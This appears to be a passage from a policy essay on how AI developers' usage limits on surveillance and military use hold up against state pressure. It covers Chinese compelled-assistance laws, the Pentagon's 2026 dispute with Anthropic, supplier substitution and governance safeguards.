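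The provider also needs the right to suspend service. Microsoft could cite its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians in any country, a broader rule than Anthropic's. Under Nimbus, exposing the surveillance would not be enough to let a provider cut off the customer. A provider has to secure that right when it signs the contract, and a large customer can insist on removing it, as GSA tried to do with its draft "irrevocable" licence.

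Microsoft could also easily afford to lose Unit 8200 as a customer. In 2023 it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to the leaked documents, but its total revenue in the 2025 financial year alone was more than $280 billion. Employee protests and investor pressure gave it further reasons to act. Keeping the data in Europe added a legal risk. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

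Israel could move its business elsewhere, but unlike the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, it had few other ways to punish an American company. None of the three providers cut off a military or intelligence agency of its own national government. These cases are therefore little evidence that a provider would cut off its own government, the one most able to retaliate, over domestic surveillance.

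A cutoff can also push a state towards suppliers that have given up the right to cut it off. Israeli defence units moved to Amazon and Google, the two companies that reportedly cannot suspend their service. If all three companies had kept and used that right, Unit 8200 would have had to store its recordings itself. Sariel had turned to Microsoft because military servers could not hold everything, but a source familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that buying more servers would have cost significantly less than using Azure. Even a cutoff by the whole industry might therefore only have delayed the archive.

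## Chinese developers' duty to assist intelligence and security organs

Several laws subject Chinese AI developers to compelled assistance, a duty to help state agencies whether or not the company agrees. These developers have much less choice about serving their own government than Microsoft, which could decide for itself whether to keep serving an Israeli intelligence unit. The laws also affect the American debate over usage restrictions, since one argument against such restrictions is that Chinese competitors have none.

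### The National Intelligence Law

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017. It last amended the law in April 2018, according to *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a translation by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

Critics of Chinese technology companies usually quote Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国国家情报法*, 2020). It requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies, including the state security organs and the intelligence units of the police and military, to demand "necessary" support.

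Intelligence officers with approval and identification may enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take files. They may also requisition communications equipment and buildings, but the state must pay for them. The law does not specify whether "support" includes building or retraining an AI model. Article 12 lets the agencies form cooperative relationships with companies and commission work from them, which suggests the agencies would normally obtain a new product by agreement.

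Other articles limit these powers. Intelligence work must follow the law and respect human rights. Officers may not exceed their authority or leak trade secrets or personal information, and those who do face punishment. Anyone may report an abuse, and nobody may retaliate. A rough English translation, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), renders this as a right to "sue", but the Chinese word means making an accusation to the authorities. A company that objects to a demand can therefore complain, but the law does not give it a way to challenge the demand in court.

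### Who may ask, and what refusal costs

The Cybersecurity Law is more specific about technology companies. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), its amended version took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised fines for violations of cybersecurity duties. Article 30 in CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires "network operators" to give the police and state security agencies technical support for lawful national security work and criminal investigations. Anyone who provides a network service is an operator, which would include a company that runs a chatbot. Operators must also keep network logs for at least six months, so they usually have records to provide.

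CSET's translation contains no penalty for refusing this support. In JETRO's *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法* (2026), Article 70 sets a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if the company still refuses after a warning order, or if the case is serious. JETRO's version is probably the complete one, because the original 2016 law had a similar penalty.

Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through a strict approval procedure, but the law does not require court approval. According to China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), state agencies may collect only the data they need for their duties, and companies may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official permission.

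Under the Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015, telecom and internet companies must provide technical interfaces and decryption. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, requires companies to assist investigations into spying. Article 3 of that law also promises respect for human rights and the lawful interests of organisations (LexisNexis, *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)*, 2023).

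| Law | Who may ask | What the company must provide | Penalty for refusing or obstructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | State security, police and military intelligence | "Necessary" support | For obstruction, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution |
| Cybersecurity Law | Police and state security | Technical support | Up to 500,000 yuan, and up to 100,000 for the managers responsible |
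| Data Security Law | Police and state security | Data | Up to 500,000 yuan, and up to 100,000 for the managers responsible |
| Counter-Terrorism Law | Police and state security | Technical interfaces, decryption | At least 200,000 yuan; in serious cases, managers can also face up to 15 days' detention |
| Counter-Espionage Law | State security | Information and data about suspected spying | The Data Security Law's fines for withholding data; up to 10 days' detention for obstruction |

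The National Security Law adds a general duty to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and relevant military organs, according to China Justice Observer (2020). The inclusion of military organs matters because most of the laws in the table do not let the army make demands.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, found no article in the National Intelligence Law that explicitly lets anyone refuse a request for information, access or support, and no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it. A company could still argue that a demand is unlawful or unnecessary, but the law doesn't define "obstruct", so officials could treat a plain refusal as an offence. China's Administrative Litigation Law allows many lawsuits against government agencies but excludes acts of state such as those in defence and foreign affairs. No Chinese AI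 developer is publicly known to have sued an intelligence agency.

Telling users about a request would also be risky. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires secrecy, and Article 29 punishes leaks of related state secrets with up to 15 days' detention or prosecution. A developer could perhaps publish a general warning that it complies with Chinese law, but it could hardly disclose that military intelligence had asked for a particular user's prompts.

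The fines are small. At the exchange rate CSET gives, 500,000 yuan is about $74,000, which a large technology company could easily pay. If Chinese companies comply, they must usually have reasons other than the fines.

### The dispute over the law's reach

Tanner, a specialist in Chinese law enforcement, argued that the National Intelligence Law moved citizens' duties from "defense" to "offense". Earlier laws had mainly required people to help stop foreign spies, but this one required them to help China's own agencies gather intelligence. He pointed out that the law never defines intelligence work and ties it to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which can include almost any political, economic or technological question. He noted that an explicit reference to "enterprises" was removed from the draft before the law passed, but doubted that companies had gained much because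 the final text still covers "organisations".

Gu Bin, a Chinese law professor, replied that intelligence work under the law must be "defensive in nature", a claim that The Diplomat (2019) quotes and disputes. Article 11 partly supports him by directing the agencies to collect information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China. But Article 2 also tasks them with informing major national decisions, for which a government may want much more than information about threats.

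Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who translates Chinese legislation, thinks foreign commentators read too much into the law. Article 7 is indeed often quoted without its reference to legality, or as if it allowed any official to order a company to do anything. The duty applies to lawful intelligence work, and Article 14 limits demands to necessary support. But these limits may change little in practice if an agency decides what is necessary and a company has no court to appeal to.

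The argument over this duty took on practical importance when the United States tried to exclude Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment. Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to US regulators. A Chinese vice-minister, Zhang Yesui, acknowledged that organisations must assist intelligence work but said China asks its companies to obey local law abroad, the Financial Times reported. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* objected that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. It added that Huawei had also promoted a review by the law firm Clifford Chance that warned against treating it as a legal opinion on Chinese law.

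Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, rejected Zhong Lun's analysis in *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019). He acknowledged that another American scholar, Jacques deLisle, largely supported Huawei's position. But Clarke considered the Communist Party's power over companies more important than the wording of the statutes. A legal opinion showing that a company had a right to disobey the Party is of little use if no court will protect the company when it does.

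The small fines support Clarke, since the government has much stronger ways to punish a company. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. The sale would have been the largest in history. AI developers also depend on official goodwill, because they must register public chatbots with the internet regulator. The state has also acted against individuals without legal authority. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* cites the "extra-legal renditions" of Hong Kong booksellers.

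Chinese companies' duty to help with surveillance at home is clearer than any duty to spy on foreigners, which is the subject of much of this dispute. The Cybersecurity Law requires them to provide technical support for criminal investigations, and inciting "subversion of state power" is a crime in China. Police can therefore make an ordinary legal request for help identifying the author of a critical post. A Chinese developer's promise to allow only lawful uses of its model would not protect that author.

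### Military and police use of Chinese models

Procurement notices are the best public evidence that Chinese security agencies use these models, because agencies write them to obtain products rather than to impress foreign readers. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from that year in which bodies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, mentioned DeepSeek models, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The same month, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, published an analysis of how both the military and the police use DeepSeek. Tenders show what an agency wanted, but they don't establish that a contractor delivered a working system or that DeepSeek took part.

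Manufacturers and researchers want to attract attention, so their announcements are weaker evidence. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Such claims clearly show military interest in the model but give little information about what soldiers use.

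US officials have made more serious accusations but published less evidence. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. The official said that procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, and that the company had provided technology services to military research institutes. Reuters could not independently verify the records, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions. Even if the count is right, most of the mentions could come from contractors who downloaded the model. Providing services to research institutes would show willing help, but the official published no evidence that DeepSeek had done so.

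Other Chinese developers have denied similar accusations. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, saying the company's research helped modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memorandum that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the accusation false, and the newspaper could not verify it. Neither a company's denial nor an unpublished intelligence claim is strong evidence on its own, because Alibaba could not easily admit to secret work and the US government is competing with China.

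### Open weights and the developer's consent

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. The PLA can download these models, run them on its own network and adapt them without telling the developer, so it does not have to invoke Article 14 or any other assistance law to use them.

At least one Chinese developer has prohibited military use of its models in writing. The licence for DeepSeek's early models banned "military use in any way", though the company had no practical way to enforce the ban against the PLA. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that has no such restriction.

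American developers have the same problem with open weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta said its licence did not allow this, but the PLA already had the model.

Assistance laws matter more for resources that only the developer has, which may include unreleased models, engineers who can adapt a model to a particular task, and records of what people typed into its chatbot. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores personal information on servers in China, where the police and state security agencies can demand it. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws may also compel Chinese employees of American companies in China to help with intelligence work.

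### Compelled assistance in the United States

American agencies can also force companies to help, sometimes with harsher penalties for refusal than those in the Chinese statutes. In 2007 Yahoo refused a secret order to hand over foreign users' communications. The government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, more than three times the maximum fine for refusing technical support under China's Cybersecurity Law. Yahoo challenged the order in the surveillance court, lost, and complied. The public learned the details in 2014.

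U.S. demands are often secret too. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records without a judge's prior approval and forbid the company to tell the customer. But the company can challenge the demand and the secrecy order in court, and may publish the approximate number of letters it receives. Tanner drew the same contrast in 2017, noting that several American companies had sued over such demands.

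Apple's dispute with the FBI shows what a company can do when it may speak publicly about a government demand. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter explaining why the company would fight the order. The FBI withdrew its case the following month after it found another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to write the software. By then, a judge in a separate New York case had refused to make Apple unlock a suspect's phone.

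The US government also tried to compel Anthropic, by threatening to use the Defense Production Act. The company filed two lawsuits, winning one and losing the other, so American law gives a developer no reliable protection. But Anthropic could criticise the Pentagon in public, obtain the government's records through a court and keep operating after it lost. A Chinese developer that challenged the PLA in the same way would take a far greater risk, even if Daum is right about what the National Intelligence Law says.

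### The argument from rivalry with China

Meta and Google cited international competition when they relaxed their bans on military use. Supporters of "any lawful use" can extend this reasoning to Anthropic's two limits, arguing that if Chinese developers must give their government whatever it wants, an American developer that withholds anything from its own government weakens its country.

Chinese developers generally cannot keep a useful model from their government, either because of the Party's power or because the weights are public. The Chinese state can still accept limits itself. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily verify the other's compliance, but the agreement shows that rivals can give up a use together when both consider it too dangerous.

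The claim that American limits weaken the US military has less support, since nobody has publicly named an operation that the limits prevented and the Pentagon has other American suppliers. Dropping the limits would not stop the PLA from using DeepSeek. To show that one supplier's restriction affects the military balance, the Pentagon would have to show that the forbidden use matters in war and that no other supplier can support it.

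Suppose Chinese drones can choose targets in a fraction of a second, while American drones wait for a person whose radio link the enemy is jamming. The Americans could lose battles because of that delay. The Pentagon might then reasonably accept an autonomous weapon that makes more mistakes than it would tolerate elsewhere. This is a good reason to want at least one capable supplier without Anthropic's limit, and to test such weapons thoroughly. But it does not require every developer to drop the limit, and it does not make an unreliable model any better at telling soldiers from civilians.

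The argument is much weaker for mass domestic surveillance, because watching Americans does little to help the United States fight China. The FBI can already investigate people it has reason to suspect, and Anthropic's limit applied only to surveillance without individual suspicion. A model searching everyone's data might find some Chinese agents inside the country, but it would also raise many false alarms, probably often about Americans with family or business in China.

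A country that refuses domestic surveillance might also give up some growth in its AI industry. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese facial-recognition companies developed more products and exported more after winning security contracts. But American developers have huge commercial markets, and the government could support them by buying AI for hospitals, tax offices or scientific research instead.

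## What makes a developer's limits hold or give way

An American developer can refuse its government more safely than a Chinese developer can. But refusing changes what the state does only if the state can't easily buy the same capabilities elsewhere. To keep refusing, the developer must also be able to withstand the consequences.

### Finding another supplier

Suppose five companies could each supply a model for some disputed use, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The state therefore has about a 67 percent chance of finding a willing supplier, even though any one company will probably refuse. To lower that chance below 10 percent, each company would have to refuse about 98 percent of the time.

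Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are correlated. Suppose each of five companies refuses the state's demand 80 percent of the time. If all five always decided alike, the state would find a willing company only 20 percent of the time. If one company always accepted when the other four refused, the state would always find one, even with the same refusal rate for each company.

Developers tend to refuse together because they hire from the same small group of researchers and answer to much the same public. But when one refuses, a rival can take the contract, as OpenAI did on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The government can also make every supplier more willing to comply by punishing the first to refuse. National Law Review points out that the D.C. Circuit's ruling may turn FASCSA into a tool against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational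 needs.

Suppose each company refuses with probability 0.95 when the government asks and 0.65 when it threatens. If the two situations are equally common, the average probability of refusal is still 0.8. But the government finds a supplier about 23 percent of the time by asking and 88 percent of the time by threatening. Since the government decides whether to threaten, the average is little reassurance.

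Of the four companies that won Pentagon awards in July 2025, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and the other three later signed agreements for classified work. If each had independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance of three or more signing would have been under 3 percent. Either the companies were much more willing to sign than this assumes or they were responding to the same pressures, and one episode isn't enough to tell which. The comparison is also rough because OpenAI obtained some limits of its own and xAI's terms are unknown.

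Some suppliers may stop selling to the government. TechNet and three other trade associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. Departures would shrink the pool of suppliers, but the companies with the most qualms about unrestricted use would probably leave first, so those that stayed would be more willing, on average, to accept it.

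### Seven months to replace Claude

Finding a willing supplier does not immediately give the military a working replacement. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude within 180 days covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions where "no viable alternative exists".

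The Pentagon missed the deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that the work in Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources contradicted him in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, saying that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using it in late September, including in operations against Iran. The sources were anonymous, but Michael had an interest in making the transition look smooth. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, 220 days after Hegseth ordered the phase-out.

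Much of the delay came from the tools and workflows people had built around the model. Palantir had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to create prompts and workflows for Maven, and had to rebuild parts of the software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. TechNet adds that contractors often cannot tell which lines of their code Claude helped write.

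Staff also resisted the change. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes some who delayed it in the hope of a settlement and others who went back to searching data in Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished sooner, so it either hurried the approvals or had easier replacements than he expected.

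The seven-month changeover shows that switching was expensive but possible. The changeover gave Anthropic little bargaining power because the Pentagon kept using its existing copies of Claude while it looked for alternatives.

The next supplier to refuse will probably have less leverage than Anthropic did. Michael said that relying on any single model had been a mistake, and the Pentagon now uses several. He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, though a contractor had complained in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Even if Michael exaggerated, an agency that already runs three models can drop one more easily.

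### Anthropic's losses and its growth

Anthropic predicted in court that the government's full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Yet *From record IPO to market surge* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that the company's revenue from January to September reached $33.24 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the blacklisting.

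Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The offer price of $83 valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed 17 percent higher, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The valuation of over $2 trillion in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) is based on the higher opening price. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion, including a private sale of shares.

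Anthropic's growth shows how refusing the Pentagon can turn out when a court intervenes quickly, but it does not show that refusal is profitable in itself. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts account for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the company could lose all of them with little effect. Hegseth's threatened boycott by defence contractors was much more dangerous, but Judge Lin blocked it within a month. Anthropic had predicted heavy losses on the assumption that the measures would stay in force.

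Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done if it had signed. Claude Code drove much of its growth, and most customers who wanted a programming tool would presumably have bought it anyway. The company might have grown faster without the dispute. It warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protection. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of actual losses. In its court declarations, Anthropic had an incentive to predict larger losses because they helped its case.

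Cause and effect may also run the other way. Anthropic could afford to refuse because its commercial sales were growing fast. A company that relied on the Pentagon for a third of its revenue would face a very different choice.

Even a rich developer is vulnerable, because the government has other powers over it. In June the Commerce Department placed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Whatever the department's reasons, the episode shows how quickly the government can interrupt sales that have nothing to do with the military.

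### Staff, users and the public

In late February 2026 several hundred Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to support mass domestic surveillance and killing without human oversight. They warned that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the others would give in, and wanted the companies to refuse together so that it could not replace one with another.

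Some OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March, in their personal capacities. In the case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 38 employees of major AI companies argued in a brief that the government's measures would chill professional debate about the risks of AI. The court cited their brief when it found that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The brief probably made little difference to the result, because the government did not dispute that point.

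Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation should have received more deliberation. Such a resignation draws attention but also removes an internal critic.

Consumers reacted within a day. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on 28 February from the day before. That increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because few people delete the app on a normal day and some who deleted it that day may have returned. Claude had also been gaining users since its Super Bowl advertisements earlier that month.

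The reaction still seems to have changed OpenAI's contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March the company announced the amendment on domestic surveillance. OpenAI might have strengthened the terms anyway, but the timing and Altman's explanation suggest that criticism at least sped up the change.

Google's staff had less success. Their protests ended the company's work on Project Maven in 2018, but in April 2026 it signed its classified agreement despite the letter. An employee who objects can threaten to leave for a competitor, but this threat is weaker when most competitors also work for the Pentagon. The YouGov/Economist poll found more public support for companies' limits than for unrestricted military use, but this preference doesn't hurt officials politically unless people also vote on it.

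### Whether rivals undercut the refusal

OpenAI weakened Anthropic's position when, on the day of the deadline, it agreed to supply models for classified networks. The Pentagon no longer had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and going without a leading model. Altman had said publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, but that did not commit him to waiting until Anthropic had secured them.

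OpenAI's amended contract also appears to restrict domestic surveillance more than the law requires. This restriction is close to one of the two limits the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic, though its wording is weaker. Anthropic's refusal to drop those limits may have helped OpenAI get it, because the Pentagon wanted a replacement quickly, which probably gave OpenAI more bargaining power.

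Google signed two months later and, according to press reports, obtained only a statement of what AI should not be used for. By then the Pentagon had other suppliers and needed Google less. Google may also have asked for less, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that bargaining power made the difference. If it did, the best time for a developer to insist on a limit is before the state finds a second supplier.

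### What a kept limit achieves

Keeping a limit can mean that the developer sticks to its policy, that the state does not use AI for the forbidden purpose, or that the public learns what the state wanted. A developer can achieve any of these without the others, though people often treat them as one achievement.

Anthropic still had its two bans when its shares began trading, nine months after Hegseth's deadline. But the bans restrict only customers that use Claude. After the Pentagon moved its classified work elsewhere, they restricted the department they were written for only in whatever uses of Claude it has kept.

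There is no good public evidence that officials abandoned, narrowed or delayed a surveillance programme or weapon because no supplier would allow it, though records of such a decision would almost certainly be classified. The Pentagon maintained throughout its dispute with Anthropic that the law already prohibited the uses that worried the company. If the Pentagon had no plans for such uses, Anthropic's bans prevented nothing during the dispute, though they might have restrained a later administration. If it did have plans, it could have turned to another supplier or used models whose weights anyone can download.

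The lack of evidence doesn't show that the bans failed, because an official may have dropped an idea after reading the contract and never written it down. No one has shown that the Pentagon has used a replacement model to profile Americans or choose targets without a human decision. OpenAI's amendment may be preventing some surveillance now, but outsiders can't check.

Anthropic's clearest achievement is that the public learned of the demand. The company's refusal and lawsuits brought out the emails, Michael's memorandum and the technical details of Claude Gov, and senators were drafting bills within two weeks of the break. A developer that quietly signed or walked away would have revealed none of this. But Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, and the publicity hasn't yet produced a law.

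### Common terms across suppliers

If every leading developer insisted on the same ban, a state could not get around it by changing suppliers. The open letter's signatories wanted something like this.

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on such terms. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good motives are not a defence. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott, even though better pay might have improved their clients' defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding to protect public safety.

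A shared ban on mass surveillance differs from both cases because it would not directly raise the developers' prices. A court might therefore weigh its effects instead of automatically ruling it illegal. But few companies would want to test this in court against a government that had already called one of them a security risk.

Developers have safer options. Each can publish its own terms and decide alone to match a competitor's. They can also lobby Congress together for a law, which antitrust law generally permits. The Defense Production Act protects some agreements between competitors, but only with the government's approval, so it would be of little use against the government's own demands.

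If developers all set the same terms, the state could no longer buy elsewhere, which would also strengthen the objection to private power. Such terms are easier to defend for a narrow ban on surveillance of people who aren't suspected of anything than for a ban on a long list of military uses.

### Auditors with security clearances

A developer cannot see how a customer uses its model on a classified network, but an outside auditor with the right clearance could check. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, so the auditor could examine the scores, sample the prompts behind the highest ones and tell the developer only whether the customer had broken a restriction.

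But the executive branch grants clearances and can withdraw them, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have been very reluctant to review those decisions. The government could remove an auditor who found a breach, or classify the finding. A contract would help if it gave the auditor the right to report to an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees. Those bodies can be weak or loyal to the president, but officials would have to mislead more people to hide a breach.

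### Hosting that keeps usage visible

A developer can instead supply its model only through servers where it can monitor use, as OpenAI says it does. This is the most direct way to find a breach and would also let the developer stop it.

The Pentagon has good reasons to object. Company staff might see operational secrets, and a developer that can block a forbidden request can also block a lawful one by mistake during a battle. Michael's fear of a remote shutdown was wrong about Claude Gov, but it would be justified if the developer could block requests. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" adds a legal risk for the developer.

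The two sides could reduce these problems by separating the developer's ability to monitor how its model is used from its ability to stop that use. The developer might receive only totals, such as the number of US residents whose records the model had processed that month. A total of 40 would fit ordinary investigations, but five million would be hard to explain. The contract could let the developer withhold future models after a notice period, but not interrupt the current one. An agency could still split a programme between several suppliers to keep each total low.

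### Governance that binds later executives

A usage restriction lasts only as long as the people in charge want to keep it. Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance after seven years. Anthropic now has public shareholders who may care more about revenue than about the restrictions, and its seven founders together own only about 10 percent of the company.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the shares less because of this structure, particularly after the dispute with the Pentagon. The structure gives directors legal cover to refuse a profitable contract but does not oblige them to. Directors could decide that arming a democracy serves humanity, and only shareholders with a substantial stake can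 sue them for striking the wrong balance.

Anthropic added another safeguard in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees hold no shares and would eventually choose most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change that arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic could make its two bans harder to remove by writing them into its charter and requiring the trustees to approve any change to them.

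Such a rule would be hard to correct if it was badly drafted or if circumstances changed. Anthropic has treated its limit on autonomous weapons as one that better technology might make unnecessary, so a permanent rule is better suited to the ban on mass domestic surveillance. A binding rule would also not protect a developer from government compulsion. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said in March that technology companies that "screw the military" could cause their technology to be nationalised. A government that took over a developer could rewrite its charter as well as its usage policy.
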